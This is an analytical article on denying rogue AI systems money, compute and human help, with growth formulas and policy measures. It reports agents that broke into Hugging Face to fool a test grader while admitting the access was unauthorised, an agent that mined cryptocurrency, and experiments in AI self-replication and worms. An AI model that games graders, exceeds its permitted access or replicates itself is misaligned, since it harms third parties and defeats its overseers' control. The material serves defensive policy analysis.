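# Keeping rogue AI systems out of markets, resources and power: government and international measures

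## What counts as a rogue AI system, and what it means to deny it resources

A rogue AI system is one that keeps acting in the world against the will of those responsible for it, or with nobody able to stop it. As a program, it has to run on somebody's hardware, which costs money. To last, it will probably also need people or institutions to act for it, since a program cannot sign for a parcel or appear in court. Resource denial means measures that stop a rogue system from getting or keeping money, computing power, legal standing or human help. Researchers and governments have proposed a range of such measures and adopted some of them. The measures include identity checks at banks and at companies that rent out computers, limits on cryptocurrency, rules on legal standing, emergency shutdown powers and agreements between states.

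Most rogue AI systems would be AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as browsing, running code or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. The ordinary, desirable kind is an authorised agent, which stays within its permissions and has an identifiable person or firm responsible for it. For example, an authorised agent might book flights on its owner's card and within its owner's budget. A measure against rogue systems has a drawback if it also blocks agents like this one.

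### Four situations that share a name

People use the word "rogue" for at least four situations, and the measures that help differ from one to the next.

The mildest case is an agent that oversteps its user's instructions, such as a shopping agent that is told to spend £200 and spends £900. This is a nuisance and could lead to a lawsuit, but a known person started the agent and can cancel the order and switch the agent off. The agent becomes rogue only if it keeps going despite attempts to stop it.

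A system can also run without authorisation on its developer's own computers, which safety researchers call a rogue internal deployment. It uses the developer's electricity and needs no bank account or rented server, so banks and cloud companies (firms that rent out computing power over the internet) cannot stop it by refusing service. But the developer owns all the machines and can turn them off once it notices the system.

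If the system runs outside its developer's computers, on machines it has rented, hijacked or borrowed from a sympathiser, the developer can no longer switch it off. The system must then obtain its own resources. It may also spread by rogue replication, which means running new copies of itself on computers its developer does not control. Models have already copied themselves in experiments. Resource denial matters most in this situation.

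Some people deliberately release an agent to operate on its own. They give it some funds, tell it to keep itself running, and keep no off switch. They don't need a developer's permission if they use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numerical parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Some people have already designed agents to own their funds. Such an agent may be doing exactly what its maker hoped, but it still counts as rogue if nobody can stop it, which is why the definition needs its second half.

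### Why a system might go after money at all

Money can be useful to an AI system even if nobody gave it the goal of getting rich. A system trying to prove theorems and one trying to sell shoes would both get further with more computing power, which money can buy, and neither could pursue its goal after being switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it in *Superintelligence* (2014). *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes it among the ways rogue systems could come about. The essay describes people who build or instruct a dangerous system on purpose, designers who specify a goal that fails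 to capture what they meant, and systems that adopt intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, in pursuit of their final ones.

Critics of the inference include the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who used decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) to analyse an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent would be biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but not generally towards acquiring resources. A system also may not plan far enough ahead to seek money, even if money would help it.

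Resource denial does not depend much on how this argument is settled, because a system needs a server whether a person told it to survive or it developed that goal on its own.

### The resources, and what a power base is

Computing power is the one resource a rogue system cannot do without, because it can do nothing unless a machine is running it. Money comes next, since it buys computing power and most other things. Legal standing means the ability to own property, make contracts and sue, either in the system's own name or, far more likely, through a company. Human help ranges from a courier who thinks he works for an ordinary firm to a follower who knows he is working for the system. Influence over institutions is the vaguest category. It could involve a regulator who delays action, or a business that relies on the system and doesn't want to lose it.

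A power base is a lasting stock of money, computing power, organisations and allies that lets a system survive opposition. A stolen password that expires within days is a resource but not a power base, because it would not be enough to withstand a police investigation. A system could better withstand one if it had servers in several countries, in the names of several companies, with income to pay for them and lawyers to contest a seizure.

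Containment and shutdown are better-known defences than resource denial. Containment means keeping a system on the machines where its developer put it. This is the developer's job, and one failure may be enough to end it. Shutdown means finding the machines where the system runs and stopping them. Resource denial is possible even when nobody knows where the system is. For example, a bank can turn away a customer with no verifiable identity without knowing that the customer is software or where its servers are.

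Denying resources also has weaknesses. Honest customers have to go through the same checks, and a system that steals what it needs avoids them. Denial alone doesn't shut a system down unless the system runs out of computing power altogether. It leaves the system with less money and slows it down while people search for it, but this doesn't help if the system can do its damage within hours using what it already has.

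### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI has published a long technical report on the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study the risks of AI systems.

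OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use only that flaw to obtain a secret string called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that gave them no intended route to the internet or to one another. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to test the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

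Many of the 898 tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them started leaving messages for others in a software store that all the sandboxes shared, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had left over 70,000 messages and files there.

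The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But they had concluded from the published paper on the test that a grader would check their logs and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. (OpenAI used no such grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting what they had.) So they set out to fool the grader, and they wanted to know how it worked so that they could do so. Some of them guessed that they might find this information at Hugging Face.

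On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised worker to administrator-level access across several clusters. About 700 agents took part, and many acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

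Then, at around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them. This is very unlikely to have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

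According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one machine, and obtained production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also used a stranger's account at a storage service to keep credentials and attack tools from 9 to 13 July, and a customer's server at the cloud company Modal as a relay to the internet. The agents had therefore acquired computing power and access, some of it outside OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI lists no money or company among their gains.

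Human help came up once, when an agent noticed that it could reach someone's email credentials and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea after one of them vetoed the email as social engineering.

It is harder to say whether the agents sought a power base. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to sort by motive the written reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The second figure deserves caution, because the agents that did the sorting ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check the tags closely. The infrastructure that the attacking agents discussed also had an obvious use in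 cheating on the test. When some of them found that their stolen keys no longer worked, they waited or posted a note to say so, which is not what one would expect from a system fighting for its survival. Fortune (2026) similarly quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own postmortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

They most likely collected access to pass a test and had no plans beyond it. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, so that question remains open.

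However, resources can outlast the agents that acquired them, even if no human or machine planned it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the shared software store and used it to regain administrator access there.

By the definition above, these agents were rogue for several days, because they kept acting against the will of the company responsible for them. They could still be stopped throughout, because the models ran on OpenAI's computers and only small scripts that fetched their instructions ran at Hugging Face. Containment failed, an apparently accidental shutdown stopped most of the activity, and denial, through revoked keys, stopped the rest. Deliberate shutdown was slower than one might expect, given that OpenAI was switching off its own machines. Its monitoring had raised an alert about an earlier episode on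 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. After the discovery on 20 July, OpenAI reported the whole family of research models shut down by the 23rd, then found one more version still running and stopped it on the 29th.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency

METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. A case at Alibaba, some months before the Hugging Face break-in, is more closely connected to money.

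ROME is a coding agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic of the kind that cryptocurrency mining produces. (Mining means spending computing power on calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with coins.) The team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. The violations recurred at irregular times across several runs, so the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They found in the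 logs that the agent had started those calls itself.

In one instance, the AI system had opened a connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address, of a kind that can let an outsider in. It had also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had set aside for training. Nobody had prompted it to do either, and neither helped with its tasks.

The developers name no sum and no wallet, and they report no aim on the agent's part. They call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under training, which could mean either that the agent was after resources or that the mining was merely a by-product. Press accounts went further. The title of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an escape, though the developers report an outgoing connection and no copy of the model leaving. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked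 AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* says ROME had apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it with its tasks. Nothing in the developers' account of the incident supports this motive. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the episode with the old warning about convergent goals, a link that is fair to raise as a question.

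Whether ROME was acquiring resources for itself depends partly on whose wallet the coins were going to. If the agent had no key to that wallet, it gained nothing, though someone else may have. Matching timestamps shows that the traffic came from the agent's actions, but does not rule out that an outsider had planted instructions in material the agent read. Based on what the developers have published, ROME repeatedly misused its developer's machines from the inside until people noticed, but nobody has produced the evidence needed to say that it was providing for its own future.

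### Where somebody can refuse

A rogue AI system has to deal with other people to get more than it can steal, and it does so at fairly predictable points. It needs a bank, payment firm or cryptocurrency exchange to open an account, and customers to earn money. It can use a server if a cloud company accepts its order, or if a dealer sells it one and someone plugs it in. To set up a company, it needs a registry to enter the company in its records and usually someone to sign as director. It can hire workers or meet officials only if they agree.

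At each of these points the other party can refuse. The established tool for deciding when to refuse is know your customer (KYC), the duty of a bank or other provider to identify its customers before serving them.

Refusals of this kind happened on a small scale in July 2026. When OpenAI's agents tried to get accounts and data from Hugging Face in the ordinary way, they were rejected as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. They also asked for access to private datasets, got approval for a few, and heard nothing about others. These obstacles didn't depend on anyone knowing that an attack was under way, but they didn't delay the agents for long, because the agents already had real users' credentials.

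An AI system can also get resources without any provider checking it. A self-custodied wallet is a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever holds its secret key, with no bank or exchange in between, and software can create one without anyone's permission. If the system hijacks a computer, the owner has no chance to refuse. A willing accomplice can pass every identity check honestly under their own name, then hand over what they get to the system.

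## How a rogue system could grow: the argument and the evidence

The ways around those checks matter far more if a rogue system can use what it gets to make more copies of itself. An ordinary security team can deal with one copy on a stolen server, but ten thousand copies in many countries, each earning money to pay for another, would be much harder to remove.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, November 2024) argues that a rogue AI system could grow. Researchers have since run experiments relevant to most steps of the argument, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

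### METR's argument

The argument starts with a model getting out of its developer's control. Someone might steal it, the developer might publish its parameters, or the model might copy itself to outside computers.

The copies then have to earn more than they cost to run. METR's main example is business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to pay money into the wrong account. METR estimated that rogue agents with 5% of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

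A rogue agent would have to spend that money on computing power. It has no legal identity to open an account with a cloud company, but the authors thought shell companies would probably get it past basic identity checks. Otherwise, they thought, it could use consumer graphics cards, which shops sell to anyone.

The system can use more computing power to run more copies of itself, which earn more money to buy more computing power. METR took computing power equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors as a dangerous scale. Renting that much would cost about $175 million a year, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each processor, and fraud on the scale that METR described could pay for it.

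Lastly, the population has to survive attempts to remove it. METR imagined the population spread across many hidden clusters of machines. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these clusters hidden.

The authors found no decisive barrier to any of this, but that doesn't show it is likely, and they disagreed about how likely a rogue population was to become large. The 5% figure is an assumption about what agents might capture, and nobody has measured it. For 5% to come to even $200 million, the whole market has to be worth at least $4 billion a year, and rogue agents would have to take their share from human fraudsters who can also use AI. Growth would also depend on how hard governments tried to remove the copies, and it is disputed whether a concerted effort by most of the world's governments would succeed.

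METR later gave rogue replication a lower priority than other threats, and there is a good case for doing so. A system that can run a criminal business and outlast a police investigation has to be very capable, and its developer would probably have already been using it, or something like it, inside the company for some time. If it were dangerous, it could do harm there first, without needing to earn money.

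### The growth condition

A short formula shows what the argument needs. Suppose that each copy earns *e* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run, that a new copy costs *k* dollars to set up, and that defenders remove a share *s* of the copies each day. If the system spends everything it has left over on new copies, the population grows each day by

g = (e − c)/k − s

The first part is the number of new copies each existing copy can pay for in a day. The population grows only if this number is larger than the share of copies removed each day.

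As an illustration with invented numbers, a copy that earns $72 a day and pays $48 a day for one processor at $2 an hour has $24 left over. If a new copy costs $240, each copy pays for a tenth of a new one every day, so the population grows by 10% a day if nobody removes any. At that rate it doubles about once a week, and ten copies become 10,000 in about 73 days.

If defenders remove 5% of the copies each day, the same growth takes about 142 days. If they remove 10%, the population stays the same size, and at 12% it shrinks by 2% a day and halves in roughly five weeks. Defenders can therefore win without finding every copy, as long as they keep finding them. A single raid that removes 90% of the copies sets the population back by only 24 days if the survivors go on growing at 10% a day.

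Small changes in income can also matter a lot. In this example, if earnings fall by a third, from $72 to $48, nothing is left over and growth stops, even if no one removes a copy. Below $48, the copies can't pay their own rent. A bank can therefore help without blocking every payment, especially if the system's margin is thin.

Different measures act on different terms:

| Term | What it stands for | Measures that act on it |
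|---|---|---|
| e | Earnings per copy per day | Checks at banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges; fraud prevention; marketplaces that refuse anonymous sellers |
| c | Running cost per copy per day | Identity checks at cloud companies, which may force the system to pay a middleman |
| k | Cost of a new copy | The same checks when it opens new accounts; controls on hardware sales; checks on who sets up a company |
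| s | Share of copies removed per day | Closing accounts, seizing servers, cleaning infected machines, emergency shutdown orders |

The formula treats all four terms as fixed, but they would change. Earnings per copy would fall as the population grew, because opportunities for fraud are limited and victims become more careful. The share of copies removed could rise, because a large population attracts attention, or fall, because the copies that survive a search are the hardest to find. The formula also leaves out savings. A system with savings could keep running for a while after its income stopped, so freezing them is useful.

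If the system instead hijacks computers, their owners pay for the machines and electricity, so its running costs are close to zero and it doesn't need to earn anything. The limit on new copies is then the time and skill needed to break into another machine, rather than price. The condition becomes g = r − s, where *r* is the number of new machines that each copy takes over per day.

Fixing security flaws lowers r, and cleaning infected machines raises s. Banks and exchanges have no effect on r or s, and cloud companies affect them only if the hijacked machines are theirs. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes the same condition: a network of hijacked devices could keep growing, even slowly, if the devices infected enough others.

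### Has a model got out?

Developers have already published the weights of some quite capable models, and nobody can take back the copies that people have downloaded. One of these models is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. However, GLM-5.2 takes up over a terabyte, so running it requires expensive hardware.

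The evidence on closed models concerns what they could do inside the companies that made them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used the models themselves. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

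Rob Wiblin, presenting the report for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, went further than its "plausibly", saying that models now had the means, motive and opportunity at all four companies, in pursuit of goals of their own such as getting more computing power. He also reported that David Rein of METR, who looked for weaknesses inside Anthropic, found overly broad permissions and gaps in the monitoring. But Rein found the models so bad at key parts of the process that they couldn't cause meaningful damage for now.

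Rein spent three weeks on this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he was told to imagine that he was an evil Claude trying to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. This is a sensible way to find holes in a company's defences, but it is less informative about the models, because a human did the planning and models might be bad at planning over weeks.

The break-in at Hugging Face came four months after METR's assessment window closed. It showed that hundreds of agents could work together for days against their developer's will before the developer noticed, which is more than "minimal" suggests. But those agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and did not copy the model elsewhere.

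Anthropic has described four incidents linked to internet access that its models should not have had during tests of their hacking skills. The company disclosed three of them on 30 July after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found transcripts that the scan had missed. These showed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

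A model that reaches the internet still can't run anywhere else unless its parameters get out too. But the January incident does show how long a developer can take to notice something in its own records. If a copy did get out, a seven-month delay would give it a lot of time to grow.

### Can agents earn money?

This point has the least evidence, although METR's original argument depends on it most. One reason for the gap is that a realistic test of email fraud would need real victims.

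RepliBench, a test suite from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), breaks replication down into component tasks and sets them in a closed environment, with imitation payment processors and cloud providers where possible. According to the institute, a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes all of them might still be unable to put the steps together. The first results, from 2025, cover models that are now old. The best of them could rent cloud servers but had trouble passing identity checks, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on such checks.

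In Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic had Claude manage a real automated shop in the company's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts, though a later phase with newer models went better. Claude also had help that a rogue system would lack. People stocked the shelves, and a legitimate company backed the shop, so banks had no reason to refuse it.

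Theft may be an easier way to earn money than trade. In a simulation that Anthropic reported in December 2025, agents searched 2,849 recently published smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) for previously unknown flaws. They found two, worth about $3,700. The search cost about $3,500 with GPT-5, one of the models used. In the terms of the growth condition, *e* was just above *c*. This comparison is much more useful than a market share because it includes the cost. The agents' margin would be larger today if models have become cheaper or more skilful since then, and smaller if human thieves with the same models find the flaws first.

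ROME, the coding agent at Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency, doesn't settle much either, since its developers named no sum and no wallet.

None of these cases shows an agent paying for its own computers with money it earned in a real market, with no person or company behind it. An agent may have done so without anyone publishing it. But the argument requires an agent to keep earning more than it spends, and a shop that lost money and a simulated theft that roughly broke even don't show that one can.

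### Can a model copy itself?

Researchers have tested copying much more, and the results depend heavily on what they count as a copy. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed early on that AI had crossed a "red line". In its tests, two fairly weak open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of attempts, without having to break into anything. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the work, points to gaps in the statistics and notes that the copies ran on a separate filesystem.

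*SOCK* (2025) sorts replication into levels on two scales. Copying a local file counts as replication, but copying to a neighbouring machine is harder and matters more for risk. Eight leading models completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task (65%), but reached only the second level on each scale. The benchmark tests nothing close to a defended network.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, went further in May 2026. It put agents into a test network and instructed them to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there, along with the software and instructions it needed to carry on. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers had planted one of four kinds of security flaw in each target, which the agents had to find and exploit without help.

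Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. The Decoder puts the figure for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at around 5%, so the rate rose sharply within a year. GPT-5.4 reached 33%. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in between 6% and 19% of attempts. Its newer open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 33% on a single data-centre processor, despite having less than a quarter as many parameters.

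These percentages measure two different things. The Qwen models copied their own parameters, but Claude and GPT have no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen on the target instead. A Claude agent that succeeded therefore left behind an agent much less able to do the same. Palisade did show that a new copy could attack the next machine, but after the first step the success rate would be Qwen's rather than 81%. A copy that succeeds a third of the time needs about three attempts for each new copy, and it would need more against real targets.

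The test also measured ability. The agents were following the researchers' instructions, so the results don't show whether a model would try this unprompted.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that a rogue AI could before long copy itself to thousands of computers, and that nobody could then switch it off. In the same article, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He is right that the targets were easy, because a planted flaw guarantees a way in and a real network may not have one. But the targets were equally easy for every model, so that can't explain why the success rate rose from 5% to 81%.

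Other experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about an AI getting out of control. They are probably right for now, but the two risks overlap because a criminal could launch an AI agent and then be unable to stop it.

Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and his colleagues built such a system for research and described it in a June 2026 preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms such as WannaCry exploited specific flaws that the attacker knew in advance, so fixing those flaws could stop them. The Toronto worm used an open-weight model to devise a separate attack for each machine, and it ran that model on machines it had already taken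 over. The researchers put the attacker's extra cost per infection at zero, in which case *c* and *k* drop out of the growth condition.

According to Lidovky.cz's *Virus, který přemýšlí*, the researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines with common flaws and misconfigurations. On average, the worm broke into more than twenty of them and copied itself to about twenty. The model dated from 2025 and fitted on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

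Every machine in the network had at least one flaw, and no active security software protected them. The worm also took days to reach half the network. But not all of the simplifications made its task easier, because it had none of the features for hiding itself that a real attacker would add.

### Fifteen television boxes

A model that needs a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can't run on most of the hardware that a worm would find in people's homes. Anthropic examined this problem in a study dated 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The month before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within a year or even sooner AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control).

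The study mainly covered open-weight models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. It divided replication into steps: find a device, get permission to run code on it, move the model there, start it, and repeat. Anthropic then tested parts of this process separately, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the best account of the findings.

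In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to servers. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that when the model passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at this step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

In another test, the researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box had only one to four gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had to split Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter Google model, across all 15. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. That is perhaps 25,000 words a day, and an agent may have to write thousands of words to complete a single task.

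To test spreading, the researchers set up eight imitation Android devices on Google's cloud, rather than using real television boxes, and left an unprotected way into each. GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested finished the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models were allowed to ask a larger one for help but could not make good use of it.

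However, GLM-5.2 installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server. Tom's Hardware points out that no model small enough to fit on the devices can yet do the whole job. Anthropic has demonstrated the two parts of a worm separately but has not combined them.

Speed also limits growth. According to Centrum.cz, the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running, and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. If each copy works on one device at a time and never fails, the smaller model can make at most 0.5 to 0.9 new copies a day and the larger one at most 0.16 to 0.34. A model that has to be spread over fifteen machines also needs fifteen more for each new copy. These rates are upper limits on *r*, and real growth would be much slower because many attempts would fail. Still, defenders who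 clean 1% of infected devices a day would fail to contain a worm that spread at a small fraction of these rates.

Anthropic also estimated what such a worm would gain, basing the estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked Android devices that security researchers documented at the start of 2026. A botnet of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but together they would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100 GPUs.

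A rogue population of 133,000 copies would have 0.4% of the computing power that METR took as dangerous, so the number of copies is a poor guide to what such a population can do. A botnet like this could send spam, attack websites and remain a nuisance for a long time, and a system might run on it while looking for better hardware. It couldn't do the work of a large data centre. To approach METR's threshold, the system would have to break into data centres or buy access to them. Anthropic suggests that future systems might break in, but its experiments did not show this.

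### The critics, and the forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic said that small models could be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Security specialists had mixed reactions.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was among the least impressed. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) quotes him as saying that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper, but with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic does sell AI models, and its warnings also advertise how powerful AI has become. But this study is mostly about other companies' small models, so there is somewhat less reason for suspicion than there would be with a warning about Claude.

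*What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Michael Bailey, a computer security researcher, considered the test's security flaws trivial and its network artificial, and saw the whole threat as an old botnet problem in a new form.

The flaws were trivial, but many real ones are too. According to Centrum.cz, some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the same kind of opening that Anthropic left in its imitation devices, and Kimwolf grew by exploiting boxes like these. In 2016 the Mirai botnet spread by trying default passwords. So a test with flaws this simple isn't very unrealistic for the cheapest household devices. It would be for a bank's servers, and success against household devices gives little reason to expect success against those servers.

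Anthropic has a weaker answer to the criticism that the network was artificial. It concedes that it has not publicly shown a replicator spreading on its own among real consumer devices. The network consisted of eight identical imitations on one cloud service, which did not go offline, run out of memory or sit behind home routers as real devices do.

Bailey is largely right that botnets are an old problem, so defenders have decades of practice against them. Ordinary malware can also spread much faster than a model that spends two days setting itself up. But two differences might matter. Fixing one flaw stops a conventional worm that depends on it, whereas an AI worm could look for another. And police often beat a botnet by seizing the servers its operator uses to send it commands, which doesn't work if each part can decide for itself what to do next. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at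 the University of Colorado Denver quoted in Cyprus Mail, says there may be "no single place to shut it down".

Anthropic expects a real worm to mix models and types of hardware. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes its post on "a swarm of different models". The article also quotes Anthropic's worry that slow replicators would be a sign of faster ones to come, and that the faster ones might steal the keys that give customers access to commercial models. A swarm that depended on stolen keys would be smarter, but it would again need a company's servers, and the company could cancel the keys.

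By the end of October 2026, the forecast had two months left to run, and events had neither confirmed nor refuted it. It concerns what small models will be able to do, so it could come true without any worm appearing. In June, Lidovky.cz reported that it knew of no publicly documented case of a self-spreading AI worm outside a laboratory.

Whether the forecast comes true will also depend on how strict the test is. By a loose standard, it had come true before Anthropic made it, since Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, had copied itself to another machine in a third of its attempts in Palisade's tests. But it ran on a processor that costs thousands of dollars and exploited planted flaws. A strict standard would require a small model to spread by itself across ordinary household devices, where the obstacle is partly limited memory and speed, which better models can overcome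 only to some extent. By the end of the year, a small model could quite possibly do what GLM-5.2 did in the simplified network, but a worm running on television boxes seems unlikely.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it made sense to read the post more as a hypothetical than a prediction. She said the likelihood was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

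### Would the copies survive?

The experiments barely test the remaining term in the growth condition, the share of copies that defenders remove. Palisade measured whether agents could get in, and Anthropic measured whether a model could set itself up and move on. The Toronto network had no active defences. As far as the published accounts show, nobody in any of these studies tried to find and remove the copies.

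Evidence on removal therefore has to come from real cases, and it is mixed. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents within about two days, but those agents had made no copies elsewhere. Hardly anyone watches a television box the way a company watches its production servers. The security journalist Brian Krebs, drawing on the Kimwolf research, described millions of such boxes relaying traffic for strangers without their owners' knowledge.

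## Telling a rogue system from an authorised agent

A bank or cloud company can refuse to serve a rogue AI system only if it can recognise one. Many honest customers now use software to act for them, so detecting software isn't enough. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is non-human. A rogue agent and an authorised one may run the same model and place the same order. They differ in whether an identifiable person or firm is responsible for the agent and can stop it, which the order itself doesn't show.

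A provider can ask the agent for proof of who is responsible for it, ask for proof that a human is behind the request, or draw conclusions from how the customer behaves. Both kinds of proof must come from an issuer the provider trusts. Watching behaviour requires no one's cooperation, but it produces many mistakes.

### Identifying the agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system an ID. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. Instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would hold a unique identifier and other information, such as documentation of the model, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created.

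One of the paper's examples is a user whose agent makes scam phone calls through several sub-agents. If the phone company records each caller's ID, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. According to the paper, the police could probably do this already by tracing internet addresses, but it would take longer.

Anyone can copy an ID number, so the ID needs a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The signature shows who issued the ID and that nobody has altered it. The service also has to check that the ID belongs to the agent it is dealing with, because an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

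Signed delegation records what an agent is permitted to do. A person signs a statement that a particular agent may spend up to £200 on their behalf until Friday. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it signs a narrower statement, and a shop can follow the chain of statements back to the person. A shop that checked the chain would turn down a £900 order. Zagarella (2026), in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, proposes a way to vouch for the human at the start of such a chain. The proposal is one person's draft and has no formal standing as an internet standard.

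It is harder to give lasting names to AI agents than to people or cars. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AIs have no bodies and can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. If an agent makes a thousand copies overnight, someone has to decide whether they count as one agent or a thousand. For resource denial, it is safer to count them separately and tie each one to a responsible person, because otherwise a single approval could cover every copy.

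### Know your agent, check by check

Know your agent (KYA) is a proposed set of checks on who operates an AI agent, what it may do and how its authority can be withdrawn. KYA has no settled version. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) divides it into five checks.

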